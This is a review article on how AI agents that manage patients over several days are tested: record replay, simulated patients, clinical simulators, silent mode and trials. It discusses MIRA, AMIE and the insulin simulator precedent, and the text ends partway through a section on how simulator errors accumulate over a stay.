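# Reliability of AI systems over multi-day clinical care, and what simulated testing can show

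## What AI that follows patients for days does, and how it is tested

A clinical agent is a language model that reads patient data, uses tools such as the electronic health record, and takes or proposes a series of actions. Developers are building clinical agents that work for hours or days to monitor a patient in intensive care, run a shift in an emergency department, or manage heart failure between clinic visits. An agent's horizon is the length of time, or the number of linked decisions, over which it has to keep working correctly. Ardic (2026) reviewed the field in November and found mostly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

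### From a risk score to an agent

Hospitals have used software to monitor patients for years, mostly by calculating risk scores. The Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with a commercial health record system, updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. At least 100 hospital systems in the United States used it by 2022, according to *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*. Its maker trained it on a combined outcome that included death, transfer to intensive care and resuscitation, but has not published its structure, as *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes. The National Early Warning Score, from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, also estimates patients' risk, but its formula is public. Both systems produce only a number, which a nurse or doctor must interpret and act on.

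Such tools are largely "stateless", a term used in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). They make each calculation without using the earlier course of the patient's illness, the response to treatment or the alerts already sent, so one unresolved problem can set off the same alarm repeatedly.

Yang and colleagues built ICUGuardian, an agent that monitors patients for whatever a clinician describes in ordinary language. Every hour it queries the record and runs calculations using a set of 56 tools, compares the results with a stored account of the patient's course, and decides whether to alert. A fixed rule blocks repeat alerts unless the problem has worsened or come back. The agent also writes a summary every 12 hours and answers questions at any time. It does not order treatment, though other agents do, at least in simulation.

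*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes a slower-moving case, in which a hypothetical agent monitors a patient on the blood thinner warfarin. The agent would follow the trend in clotting tests, look for a missed dose or a new drug that might explain a change, and then either notify someone at once or schedule a review. A human would have to approve any change of dose. Handing a decision to a clinician is called escalation, and much of an agent's safety depends on when it escalates.

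Many systems called "agents" do much less. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies published up to June 2025. In about 92% of them, the agent could not start work on its own when something happened to the patient, and in about 98% it could not detect that performance was drifting. Newer systems such as ICUGuardian do more, but *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly of medical imaging, still found no system that runs an entire clinical workflow with humans stepping in only for exceptions.

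The data an agent receives and the decisions it faces depend on the setting. On an ordinary ward, vital signs may arrive a few times a day, while intensive care produces a dense stream of data and requires urgent decisions. In an emergency department, a dozen patients may also compete for the same beds and staff. Home monitoring provides the least data, and nobody is at the bedside. *Intelligent Clinical Decision Support System for Managing COPD Patients* describes a system for patients with chronic lung disease that calculated its warning score once a day. The American government's ADVOCATE programme aims to have agents take on heart failure care at home. Hospitals are at an early stage too. ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026) reported that Great Ormond Street in London had just begun a programme on how to fit agents safely into its workflows.

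### An invented admission

In this invented example, a 74-year-old woman arrives at hospital with heart failure. Fluid has collected in her lungs and legs, and her kidneys are working less well than they did a month ago. She weighs 84 kg, but on day one a nurse copies 80 kg from an old clinic letter into the record. The team gives her a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass fluid, and tracks her weight to see whether the drug is working.

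By the next morning she has lost 1.5 kg and weighs 82.5 kg, but the record shows a gain of 2.5 kg. Her kidney tests have worsened. In heart failure, this can mean that too much fluid remains in the body, which calls for more diuretic, or that too much has been removed, which calls for less. The false weight gain favours the first explanation, and so a higher dose. Overnight, another nurse has typed a note that the first weight in the record came from a letter. The note can affect the dose only if it reaches the person or agent choosing it.

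Her 72-hour stay divides into 144 half-hour windows, and an agent could reassess her in each one. It also spans six 12-hour shifts, with five handoffs between them. A handoff is the transfer of information and responsibility for a patient when the shift or the team changes. The half-hour window comes from *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a test built on intensive care records. In those records, the average time between one clinical action and the next was 22.3 minutes, and 80.3% of next actions fell within half an hour. Clinicians act less often on a heart failure ward, so in many of the 144 windows the right decision would be to do nothing.

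A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Three days of records may not fit, or may fit but make the one important line hard to find. Shen and colleagues compared giving the model the full history, giving it only the recent stretch, retrieving passages that seem relevant, and keeping structured notes that the system updates. An agent's memory consists of the notes, summaries and retrieved records that carry information beyond the context window. ICUGuardian's memory consists of five linked files, for monitoring plans, patient states, alerts, questions answered and the 12-hour summaries. If a summary in such a file keeps "admission weight 80 kg" and drops the nurse's note, the mistake will affect every later decision.

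The model is only one part of the agent. In *Asclepius*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "harness" to mean everything around a fixed model that governs how it does a task: its instructions, its tools, the order of steps, and the way several agents coordinate. In their simulated emergency department, Anthropic's Claude Code scored 2.69 out of 5 for carrying out critical actions with little more than a task description, and 3.67 inside their full harness. A test result therefore applies to a model and harness in combination, and a hospital that changes either one has a different agent.

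### The kinds of test

Six kinds of test are in use. They differ in whether anything in the test can react to the agent, and for how long.

| Test | Can the patient respond to the agent? | Can staff respond? | Length of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | No | No | One answer |
| Record replay | No, the course is fixed | No, their past actions are fixed too | Often 48 to 96 hours of record |
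| Simulated patients | Yes, in conversation | Usually absent | One encounter |
| Clinical simulators | Yes, by the simulator's rules | Only as a limited supply of beds and people | A six-hour shift, or a whole stay |
| Silent mode | No, the agent's output is hidden | No | As long as the hospital leaves it on |
| Prospective trials | Yes | Yes | Whole stays, or months of follow-up |

Exam questions have a fixed input, a single response and a reference answer. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, a perspective article in *PLOS Medicine*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) credit this format with much of the progress on bounded tasks such as reading images or passing licensing exams. But the examiner has already decided which facts matter. An exam version of the invented admission would give the patient's weight, and candidates would get no marks for asking where it came from.

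Record replay uses a real past admission and releases it to the agent hour by hour. *CodeClinic* (2026) offers 2,000 intensive care stays, each with 13 checkpoints, one every four hours from admission to hour 48. The agent can judge each checkpoint alone or with a rolling history, and comparing the two shows how much the history helps. Yang and colleagues followed 100 stays for longer, 72 to 96 hours, with 7,742 hourly decisions. They acknowledge replay's main weakness, which is that it cannot show how acting on an earlier alert would have changed the patient's course. If the agent advises doubling the diuretic in window 50, the kidney result in window 60 still reflects the dose the real doctors gave. The fixed record can also make an agent look better than it is, because when the agent misses a fall in blood pressure, the recorded team treats the patient anyway. Yang and colleagues left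 free-text notes out of the replay so that they would not reveal later events. This was sensible, but it would also have removed the nurse's note about the weight.

A simulated patient is an actor or a language model following a case description. The patient can answer, withhold or misremember, so the agent has to decide what to ask. *AgentClinic* turned exam questions into such encounters, and diagnostic accuracy fell, in the worst cases to below a tenth of the original figure. The models were of the Claude 3.5 generation, so the size of that drop is a poor guide to how current models would perform. The encounters are short. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, a run ends when the agent admits the patient or after ten turns. This line of work also includes Google's AMIE, which interviews patients, and MIRA, the agent in *Towards autonomous medical artificial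 intelligence agents*. Yuan and colleagues point out that its tests have mostly been untimed and confined to one patient, so the patient's condition does not worsen while the agent works.

Clinical simulators add the passage of time to testing. *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the Clinical Environment Simulator, in which each decision alters what happens next. Yuan and colleagues ran their agents through a six-hour shift in its emergency department, with 12 patients and 72 five-minute turns. Test results come back after a delay, and patients deteriorate past thresholds the agent cannot see. A second language model, called the judge, then scores the agent's work over the shift.

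Longer simulations are possible. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes simulated patients who hold a bed until they die or leave, and who compete for staff. Starting organ support, for example, takes up one nurse, one senior doctor and one resident. Such a model tracks only how many staff are free, so a simulated nurse cannot point out that the admission weight looks wrong.

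In silent mode, the agent runs on live data from real patients while staff see none of its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this as prospective testing in the intended setting that does not affect care. Silent testing exposes the agent to the late, missing and mislabelled data that a tidied research database may lack. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists what it can reveal in pathology, including technical reliability, delays and likely failures, and adds that it cannot directly establish a change in clinical decisions. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals run silent trials in very different ways, with little guidance on what to measure.

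A prospective trial is the only test in which both patient and staff can respond. The doctor can overrule the agent or trust it too much, and the patient's kidneys react to the dose she actually receives. Such trials are rare for medical AI in general. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) covers every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 5, 2025. HealthDay (2026) reports that only 2.5% of these devices were linked to a registered prospective trial.

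### What "safe over days" claims

When an agent takes a series of steps, a correct final answer is not enough to show that it did well. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues give the example of a patient with abdominal pain, whose history guides the blood tests, which guide the scan, which guides the treatment. They do not consider two agents equivalent if both reach the same diagnosis but one uses needless or badly ordered procedures. They would score the whole sequence on three dimensions. Action appropriateness is whether each step made sense at that point. Process safety is whether the agent avoided dangerous steps and omissions, such as recommending a drug without checking for reasons not to give it. Resource stewardship is whether it avoided unnecessary tests, referrals and cost.

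They want expert panels to define a range of acceptable practice rather than one correct path, because good doctors practice differently. They concede that this will be expensive and warn that developers could end up with agents that score well but aren't useful. The proposal is a clear improvement on exam scoring, but neither of its worked cases, an emergency workup and a cancer team's planning meeting, follows a patient through several days of changing staff.

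Safety over several days needs to be measured per stay. *RealICU* does this in part. For each stay, Shen and colleagues divide the number of recommendations that match actions doctors had flagged as dangerous by the total number of recommendations, then average across stays. This measures the share of advice that is harmful, not the share of patients who come to harm. An error rate that looks excellent on single cases can be unacceptable over a three-day stay. Suppose the agent in the invented admission makes one decision in each of 144 windows, and each decision carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm. The chance of at least one such event during the stay is 1 − 0.999^144, or about 13%. At 1 in 10,000, it is about 1.4%.

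The formula's weak assumption is that harmful decisions are independent of one another. One wrong patient weight can distort a dozen doses, so harmful decisions cluster. More hospital stays pass without incident than the formula predicts, and a few go badly wrong. Two agents with the same average rate of harmful decisions can therefore differ widely in how many patients they harm and how severely. Tests on single cases cannot distinguish these agents because such tests leave out how one decision affects the next.

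An AI agent's rate of harmful actions should be compared with the rate for human clinicians, not with zero. Looking back with full knowledge of what happened, the physicians in *RealICU* rated 5.19% of 2,196 actions by the original clinicians as potentially harmful, and 93 of the 930 windows they reviewed contained at least one such action. Most of those windows came from busy periods, so the figures do not describe an average hour.

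Staff changes further complicate the count. The agent may follow the patient for all 72 hours while the people it reports to change five times, and a doctor starting the fourth shift may know the patient mainly through the agent's summary. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* therefore proposes counting near misses, failures to escalate and breakdowns in handoff between human and machine, as well as inappropriate actions. In the invented case, an agent could behave safely without working out the true weight, as long as it noticed that the record and the note conflicted and told whoever was on duty.

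To call such a system reliable is to claim that the rate of harm per stay remains below a stated limit across many stays of a given kind, with decisions that depend on one another and staff who come and go. People who accept that definition still disagree about what could justify the claim. Some hold that simulation can provide most of the evidence, because a simulator can run thousands of stays, including rare emergencies, without endangering anyone. Critics answer that no simulator reproduces patients, records and staff closely enough, and that only observing real patients over time can establish the rate. Others favor staged release, in which agents enter care in small steps under continuous supervision and are allowed to do more as evidence accumulates.

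## The case for validating on simulated patients

People who would rely mainly on simulation first point to emergencies that are rare on a ward. Suppose that in one heart failure stay out of 2,000, a patient's potassium falls dangerously just as she starts a drug that disturbs the heart's rhythm. A hospital with 1,000 such stays a year would see this about once every two years, and using that patient to test whether the agent notices would put her at risk. A simulator can include the emergency in every run, and the runs are fast. Yuan and colleagues' baseline agent took 78 minutes to work through a six-hour shift in a simulated emergency department. At that speed, 100 copies running in parallel would finish 1,000 shifts in 13 hours.

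A simulator can also repeat one admission many times. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a single good result may be luck. If an agent mishandles a case in 5 of 100 runs, testers know roughly how often it fails on that case and can read the five failures. On a ward they would see only one outcome, which is not enough to tell whether the agent is reliable.

Simulation also allows "what if" comparisons. In the invented admission, testers could run three versions of the same 72 hours: one with the true weight of 84 kg in the record, one with the false 80 kg, and one with the false weight plus the nurse's note about the letter. Suppose the agent gave too much diuretic in 3%, 20% and 8% of runs respectively. The copying error would have raised the overdosing rate by 17 percentage points, and the note would have lowered it by 12. A hospital cannot run that experiment,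 because no one may enter a wrong weight on purpose. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes a similar use for Organ-Agents, a model of interacting body systems in which clinicians can test the effect of delaying treatment.

Medicine already relies on simulation to train and examine staff. Doctors practise resuscitation on mannequins and interview actors in exams before they manage patients alone. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a Wharton School study, applies this approach to AI. It gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the provider's role in BodyInteract, a virtual-reality simulation package, where the model can take the actions a clinician could take in the same setting.

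### How the Clinical Environment Simulator works

Luo and colleagues proposed the Clinical Environment Simulator in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Yuan and colleagues, a group that includes Luo, later described a working version in detail. It has two parts that exchange messages. The patient engine tracks each person's illness, and the hospital engine tracks beds, staff and machines.

Each patient starts as a file built from a de-identified emergency visit. The file holds the history, the examination findings and the first vital signs. It also holds what the agent has to work out for itself: the true diagnosis, the critical actions this patient needs, the acceptable places to send her, and when she will start to deteriorate.

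The agent is the only doctor in a simulated department with four beds, six nurses and one scanner of each type. In each five-minute turn, the software checks for new arrivals, assigns free beds, carries out the agent's queued orders and updates everyone's vital signs. The sickest patients go first in every queue. For a patient who is bleeding internally, the agent might spend ten minutes on a full history and examination, wait 30 minutes for a basic blood panel and 45 for clotting tests, and order a transfusion that occupies a nurse for 20 minutes. If the agent calls a specialist, the specialist takes 10 to 20 minutes to respond and knows only what the agent knows.

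Meanwhile the patient has a hidden deadline, which the simulator draws at random between 30 and 60 minutes. Until then her vital signs fluctuate around their starting values and she looks stable. If the agent has not completed the required actions by the deadline, she worsens in three phases. Completing them stops the decline, and she recovers at a pace that depends on the treatment. Intravenous fluids, for example, begin to work within 5 to 10 minutes. If her vital signs cross a set limit before the agent completes the actions, the simulator declares a resuscitation emergency that occupies the doctor for 20 to 30 minutes while everyone else waits. Patients with moderate illness, such as pneumonia, have 90 to 120 minutes, and those with minor problems never deteriorate.

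Fixed rules therefore determine when a patient gets worse. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then writes the new vital signs, examination findings and test results.

After the shift, the judge receives the answer key and a full record of the agent's actions. It scores each patient's care from 1 to 5 on each of diagnosis, critical actions, timeliness and disposition (where the patient went next). An agent that omits any required action can score at most 3 for timeliness.

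Luo and colleagues wanted to score the hospital as well as the patient. According to mHealthSpot's *Medical AI gets its own flight simulator for training*, the operational measures include length of stay, throughput and use of resources, so that an agent gains nothing by rushing one patient to the scanner at the expense of the next. They also proposed stress tests with simultaneous emergencies and network failures. Yuan and colleagues reported only the four clinical scores, used a single staffing pattern and ran each version of their agent once on each group of patients. The software allows repeated runs and deliberate stress, the advantages that supporters of simulation cite most, but neither has contributed much to the results so far.

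Most of the evidence on the simulator's realism comes from checks of its graders. According to Yuan and colleagues, an earlier validation had a physician review 2,802 items from 78 scenarios for plausibility, and the physician agreed with an automated checker on 92.5% of them. A second check compared the judge's scores with a blinded rater's on 48 encounters and found agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Both results are good, but they measure agreement between experts and software about what looks plausible and what counts as good care. Neither check followed real patients to see whether they deteriorate and recover as the simulated ones do.

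### MIRA in a sandboxed health record

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tests its agent, MIRA, without invented physiology. MIRA works in a sandboxed health record, a copy of hospital software with no connection to live care, and nearly everything it finds there happened to a real person. Its developers built 574 cases from admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Every patient had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung.

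A run begins with the patient's main symptom. MIRA, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, questions a second language model that plays the patient from the written history. MIRA then orders examinations, blood tests and scans, and receives the original results from the patient's record. It can choose among more than 85,000 options as it prescribes drugs, books operations and finally admits the patient with a diagnosis.

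MIRA's diagnosis matched the recorded one in 88.9% of cases, ranging from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia. Four board-certified doctors from a German university hospital worked through 311 of the cases, using a screen that offered the same simulated patients and tests as MIRA had. MIRA was right in 87.8% of those cases and the doctors in 78.1%. A group of six doctors, four of them still in training, reached 71.1%.

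The safety results are encouraging, but the samples are small. A physician who checked MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients found no serious drug interactions, allergy errors or doses unsuited to the patient's kidney function. Of 468 prescriptions, 15 gave the wrong route, for example by mouth instead of into a vein. In a separate test, a modified MIRA decided which patients to admit to hospital in 80 constructed cases. It admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is safer than sending home one who needs care, but 38 patients are too few to show that dangerous discharges would be rare.

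Because the whole test is software, other groups can reuse it. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* adapted its pairing of a doctor agent with a patient agent. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reran an updated MIRA on 546 admissions with three newer language models, using the released code unchanged. That study could not compare its own agent with the human doctors case by case, because the MIRA team has not published which admissions the doctors read.

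### The reviewers' objections

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the team's replies as a *Peer Review File* (2026). The first draft compared MIRA, then named AIDOC, only with the six doctors of mixed experience. Referees objected that most were trainees and none was an emergency specialist. The team replied that Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine, but it recruited the four board-certified doctors and repeated the evaluation. MIRA still led, but by about 10 percentage points instead of about 17.

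One referee also found that the scoring had produced a striking result. In the first draft, MIRA correctly listed 94.6% of the drugs patients were already taking at home, while the doctors listed only 5.1%. Many doctors had simply written "continue home meds", as they would at work, and the scoring rule counted this as listing no drugs. After the team changed the rule to give the phrase full credit, the board-certified doctors differed from the hospital record in only 11.5% of decisions. Even when doctors and an AI system are tested under identical conditions, the scoring can favor the way the AI system records its answers.

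The deepest disagreement was about realism. When MIRA orders a test that the original patient never had, the record returns "N/A". A referee called the environment static and sanitised, without real delays, shortages or ambiguous data. The team defended this as a deliberate safeguard, arguing that inventing a plausible result would require a second model that accounts for drug effects and coexisting illness. For a patient on 26 drugs, small errors in that model would affect every later decision.

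This reply is a serious argument against the Clinical Environment Simulator, which relies on such a model. A designer has to choose between using real results, which are fixed, and having a language model generate results that respond to treatment. MIRA's record holds only the first value of each test from the first 24 hours, so the agent cannot treat a low potassium and watch it recover. A test of care that lasts days has to allow that, so supporters of simulation have to accept the risk that MIRA's developers refused to take.

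The referee suggested, as a compromise, that a human clinician play the part of the health record, adding delays and supplying realistic answers to unexpected orders. The team considered this a separate study. It also declined to survey the doctors about how realistic the simulation felt, because they might no longer remember accurately, and argued that they had implicitly validated the simulation by completing the tasks. This is weak evidence of realism, since people can also complete unrealistic tasks.

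Another referee worried that the simulated patient was a "perfect historian", because its answers came from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know what was wrong. The team then audited 933 conversations and found none in which the patient gave away the diagnosis too early. They also rephrased 622 questions and got consistent answers 99.4% of the time. The audit answers the concern about leaks, but the high consistency partly supports the referee's point, because real patients who are frightened and in pain are less consistent. The referee accepted the additions but noted that only a prospective trial could fully remove the limitation.

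The selection of cases may matter most for longer care. The team kept only patients whose emergency diagnosis matched their discharge diagnosis. This was reasonable because an agent should not lose marks for missing what nobody could have known on day one. But it excluded patients whose doctors started with the wrong diagnosis and corrected it later, and an agent that follows a patient for three days must be able to make that kind of correction.

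Other objections led to changes in wording. MIRA had ordered 51.1% of the blood tests in the original records, compared with 28.3% for the board-certified doctors, and a referee saw a risk of waste and needless follow-up. The team answered that MIRA had not ordered more scans, which cost more and can do more harm. The team also acknowledged that GPT-4o might have seen the Boston records in training, so the accuracy figures could be an upper bound.

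### AMIE over three visits

Google's AMIE has gone further towards managing patients over time. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) compared it with 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India in 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Trained actors played the patients by text chat and came back with new symptoms, test results and reactions to treatment. The format comes from medical school exams. Neither the actors nor the specialists who graded the care knew whether AMIE or a doctor was providing it.

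AMIE consists of two agents. One talks to the patient, while a slower one reads clinical guidelines and writes the treatment plan. Between visits, the system keeps a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and the current plan. Both agents use these notes at the next visit. A ward agent would need a larger version of this memory.

Three specialists graded each plan, and the median rating counted.

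| Share of cases with a favourable rating | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate: AMIE | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Overall plan appropriate: physicians | 72% | 80% | 81% |
| Treatments appropriate: AMIE | 87% | 90% | 94% |
| Treatments appropriate: physicians | 66% | 62% | 71% |

AMIE was not significantly worse than the physicians on any of the 15 measures of plan quality. Its largest advantage was in precision, because it tended to name the drug, the dose and the duration where a physician might write "an antibiotic". But on a separate multiple-choice test about medicines, it answered only 73.8% of the easier questions correctly, even when it could look things up.

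Nothing in the ratings suggests that AMIE lost track of a patient between visits, which is useful evidence for testing on simulated patients. But the test of memory was easy. The stories covered weeks or months, while the actual visits were only one or two days apart, and Liévin and colleagues think this probably helped the physicians by giving them less time to forget. The updates also stayed close to the patient's main complaint, and the cases had definite answers. There was little of the old paperwork that doctors normally have to search, so an error such as a wrong weight copied from a clinic letter would have been easy to spot.

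None of these tests kept an agent working continuously for close to the length of a hospital stay. MIRA handled one emergency encounter, with a limit of 20 conversational turns and no running clock. AMIE held three separate chats and did nothing in between. The Clinical Environment Simulator ran longest, covering six simulated hours of a 72-hour admission. For example, six hours is too short for the agent to receive the result of a bacterial culture it orders, which takes about 24 hours in the simulator.

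Supporters also want tests that they can repeat quickly, because a developer could replace an agent's model before a hospital finished a long trial of it. MIRA ran on GPT-4o and AMIE on Gemini 1.5 Flash, both models from 2024, but the papers appeared in June 2026. Liévin and colleagues had already found that the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash held better conversations than their full system. Testers can put a replacement model through the same simulated cases in days.

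### The insulin precedent

Regulators have accepted simulated patients before, in diabetes. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin and have to supply it themselves. An "artificial pancreas" partly automates this. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a pump delivers insulin, and an algorithm adjusts the dose every few minutes. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, so developers used to test their algorithms on animals before trying them on people.

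In January 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials. The simulator, described in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009), contained 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Their metabolism covered the range seen in real patients. It also imitated the errors of commercial glucose sensors and the behaviour of insulin pumps.

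At its core was a set of equations that Dalla Man, Rizza and Cobelli (2007) had published in *Meal Simulation Model of the Glucose-Insulin System*. One of them tracks the glucose in the blood:

dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k1·Gp + k2·Gt

Here Gp is the glucose in blood and in tissues that exchange it quickly, and Gt is the glucose in slower tissues such as muscle. The liver adds glucose (EGP) and so does a meal (Ra). The brain and other organs take some up without insulin (Uii), and the kidneys lose some in urine when levels are high (E). The last two terms describe the movement of glucose between blood and the slower tissues. Insulin reduces the liver's output and increases uptake in the slower tissues.

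Each of these flows corresponds to something in the body that researchers can estimate. Dalla Man and colleagues fitted the original model to data from 204 people without diabetes, who had eaten a meal containing chemically labelled, traceable glucose. The diabetes version then had to reproduce the glucose swings that real patients show around meals. If it had failed, its builders could have looked for the faulty term, whereas a language model that writes a patient's next blood pressure has no such list of terms to check.

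The FDA accepted the simulator only for deciding whether an insulin algorithm was ready for human trials. Kovatchev and colleagues claimed only that simulation could cheaply expose unstable or ineffective algorithms, and they cautioned that good performance on virtual patients did not guarantee the same in real ones.

Later versions filled gaps in the first. The 2013 update, described in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man et al., 2014), improved the simulator's behaviour at low glucose levels, the main danger of excess insulin, and added glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose when it falls too far. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin et al., 2018) added changes in insulin sensitivity over the day and the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn. Extending the model from a meal to a day took until ten years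 after the FDA's decision, even though the model covers a single disease with a well-understood mechanism and sensors can measure glucose every few minutes.

The simulator helped this technology reach patients sooner, but human trials still followed because people exercise, fall ill, misjudge their meals and wear equipment that fails. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) tested one such system on 168 people. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% among those who used the system and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. One person using the system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

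The FDA has since published guidance on how it judges such models, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. The company then assesses the model's risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the simulation relative to other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. A higher-risk model needs stronger supporting evidence, which can include code checks, comparisons with laboratory or patient data, and an analysis of uncertainty.

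By this reasoning, a simulator used as the main evidence for letting an agent adjust diuretics overnight would need much stronger validation than the diabetes simulator did. The diabetes simulator weighed heavily in the decision to begin human trials, but doctors would supervise those trials closely and could stop them. The decision to let the agent adjust diuretics would depend even more on the simulator, and patients would have less protection if the simulator was wrong.

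The FDA guidance covers models built on physics or known biological mechanisms and excludes data-driven ones, such as machine learning models. It therefore does not cover simulated patients whose speech or vital signs a language model generates, or simulators that learn the course of illness from hospital records, such as the one in *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026). Developers of these systems can borrow the FDA's reasoning, but they cannot cite the guidance as a standard their simulated patients have met.

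Some developers already make a claim as limited as the one the FDA accepted for insulin. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests language models that explain to patients what to do after leaving hospital. Physicians found its virtual patients convincing, agreeing with at least 91% of the statements put to them on every criterion. They agreed less with its automated judge on whether a conversation could cause harm, mostly because the judge flagged harm too often. The study treats a strong score as "clearing a necessary screening bar". The equivalent for the heart failure agent would be using simulation to decide whether it may start in silent mode, where a simulator error would not change anyone's dose.

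## The case that simulation cannot establish safety over days

Most critics accept simulation as a way to find bad agents, but they object when a developer runs an agent through thousands of simulated stays, counts the harms, and treats the result as the rate of harm real patients would face. Some people who build simulators share this doubt. *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains agents in simulated telehealth consultations, leaves open whether the skills transfer reliably to real care. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) says that simulated environments are no substitute for prospective validation.

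The argument rests on four premises:

1. An agent's own actions lead to patient states that the simulator's makers never checked.
2. The simulator's errors accumulate as the stay goes on.
3. Staff change their behaviour once they work alongside the agent.
4. A simulator contains only the failures that someone thought to include.

A premise can hold for one simulator and fail for another, so each needs its own test.

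### Patient states nobody checked

Developers can compare a simulator with real patients only under the care those patients received. In the invented heart failure admission, the false weight might lead the agent to double the diuretic three times in one night. Few doctors would do that to a patient with failing kidneys, so hospital records contain almost no such nights. Developers therefore have little real data for checking the potassium level the simulator produces for the next morning.

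In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) reviewed simulators that learn from patient data and explained why they can get a treatment's effect wrong. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, and a model trained on their records can learn that pattern instead of the treatment's effect. One model of a consumer health campaign predicted that conversions would rise from 31% to 89% if the campaign stopped. Its developers attributed this prediction to how people had come to be exposed to the campaign.

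A forecaster can be accurate and still fail to predict which way an outcome will move when an action changes. In a test of this described by Fan and colleagues, the most accurate forecasters did no better than chance on four of the five datasets where researchers knew the right direction beforehand.

Tuning an agent in a simulator makes the problem worse, because it favours actions that the simulator wrongly rewards. In an early attempt for sepsis, researchers trained a treatment policy in a simulator built from intensive care records. They could not verify the policy in the simulator, because nobody knew how the patients would have fared under different treatment.

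Simulated conversation has the same gap. A transcript shows how a person answered one set of questions. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that the transcript does not specify the right reply when a new agent asks something else. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) concludes that success with a simulated user shows only that the agent can handle that simulator.

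Developers can test the premise on a given simulator by listing the states and doses the agent reached and counting how many had close counterparts in the validation data. A simulator like the insulin one has some protection that a language model lacks, because its equations still constrain the result at an unusual dose.

### Errors that grow with the length of the stay

Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EHRWorld* that language models fail to keep a patient's state consistent through a series of treatments, so errors build up over a long simulation. *ChronoMedicalWorld* (2026) reports the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in simulations of chronic disease over several years, where the patient's course drifted after an early error.

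The simulation lemma limits how inaccurate a simulator's predictions can become as its errors build up. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 in reinforcement learning, the study of software that learns from the consequences of its actions. The lemma measures error by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any one event. If the simulator gives a 3% chance of dangerously low potassium in the next half hour and the true chance is 4%, the total variation is at least one percentage point.

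Let ε be the largest such error in any single step, whatever the patient's state and the agent's action, and let H be the number of steps. Then:

total variation between whole stays ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

Comparing a real patient with a simulated twin shows why. The two start out identical and have the same agent. If ε is 1%, they can be matched so that both move to the same next state at least 99% of the time. While they stay together, the agent sees the same data and acts in the same way. The chance that they are still together after H steps is therefore at least 0.99^H. Adding up a 1% chance of separation at each step gives a simpler bound, which is that the chance they have separated is at most Hε.

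| Length of care | Half-hour windows | Simple bound, Hε | Tighter bound, 1 − (1 − ε)^H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 8% | 7.7% |
| 12 hours | 24 | 24% | 21.4% |
| 24 hours | 48 | 48% | 38.3% |
| 72 hours | 144 | 144% | 76.5% |

Suppose the agent harms 1% of simulated patients. After a four-hour encounter, the simple bound limits the true rate to 9%. After 72 hours, it limits the difference between the simulated and true rates to 144%, which gives no information because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100%. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual proof keeps adding error even after the two models have nothing left in common. The tighter formula that follows from this result still allows a true harm rate of up to about 77% after 72 hours.

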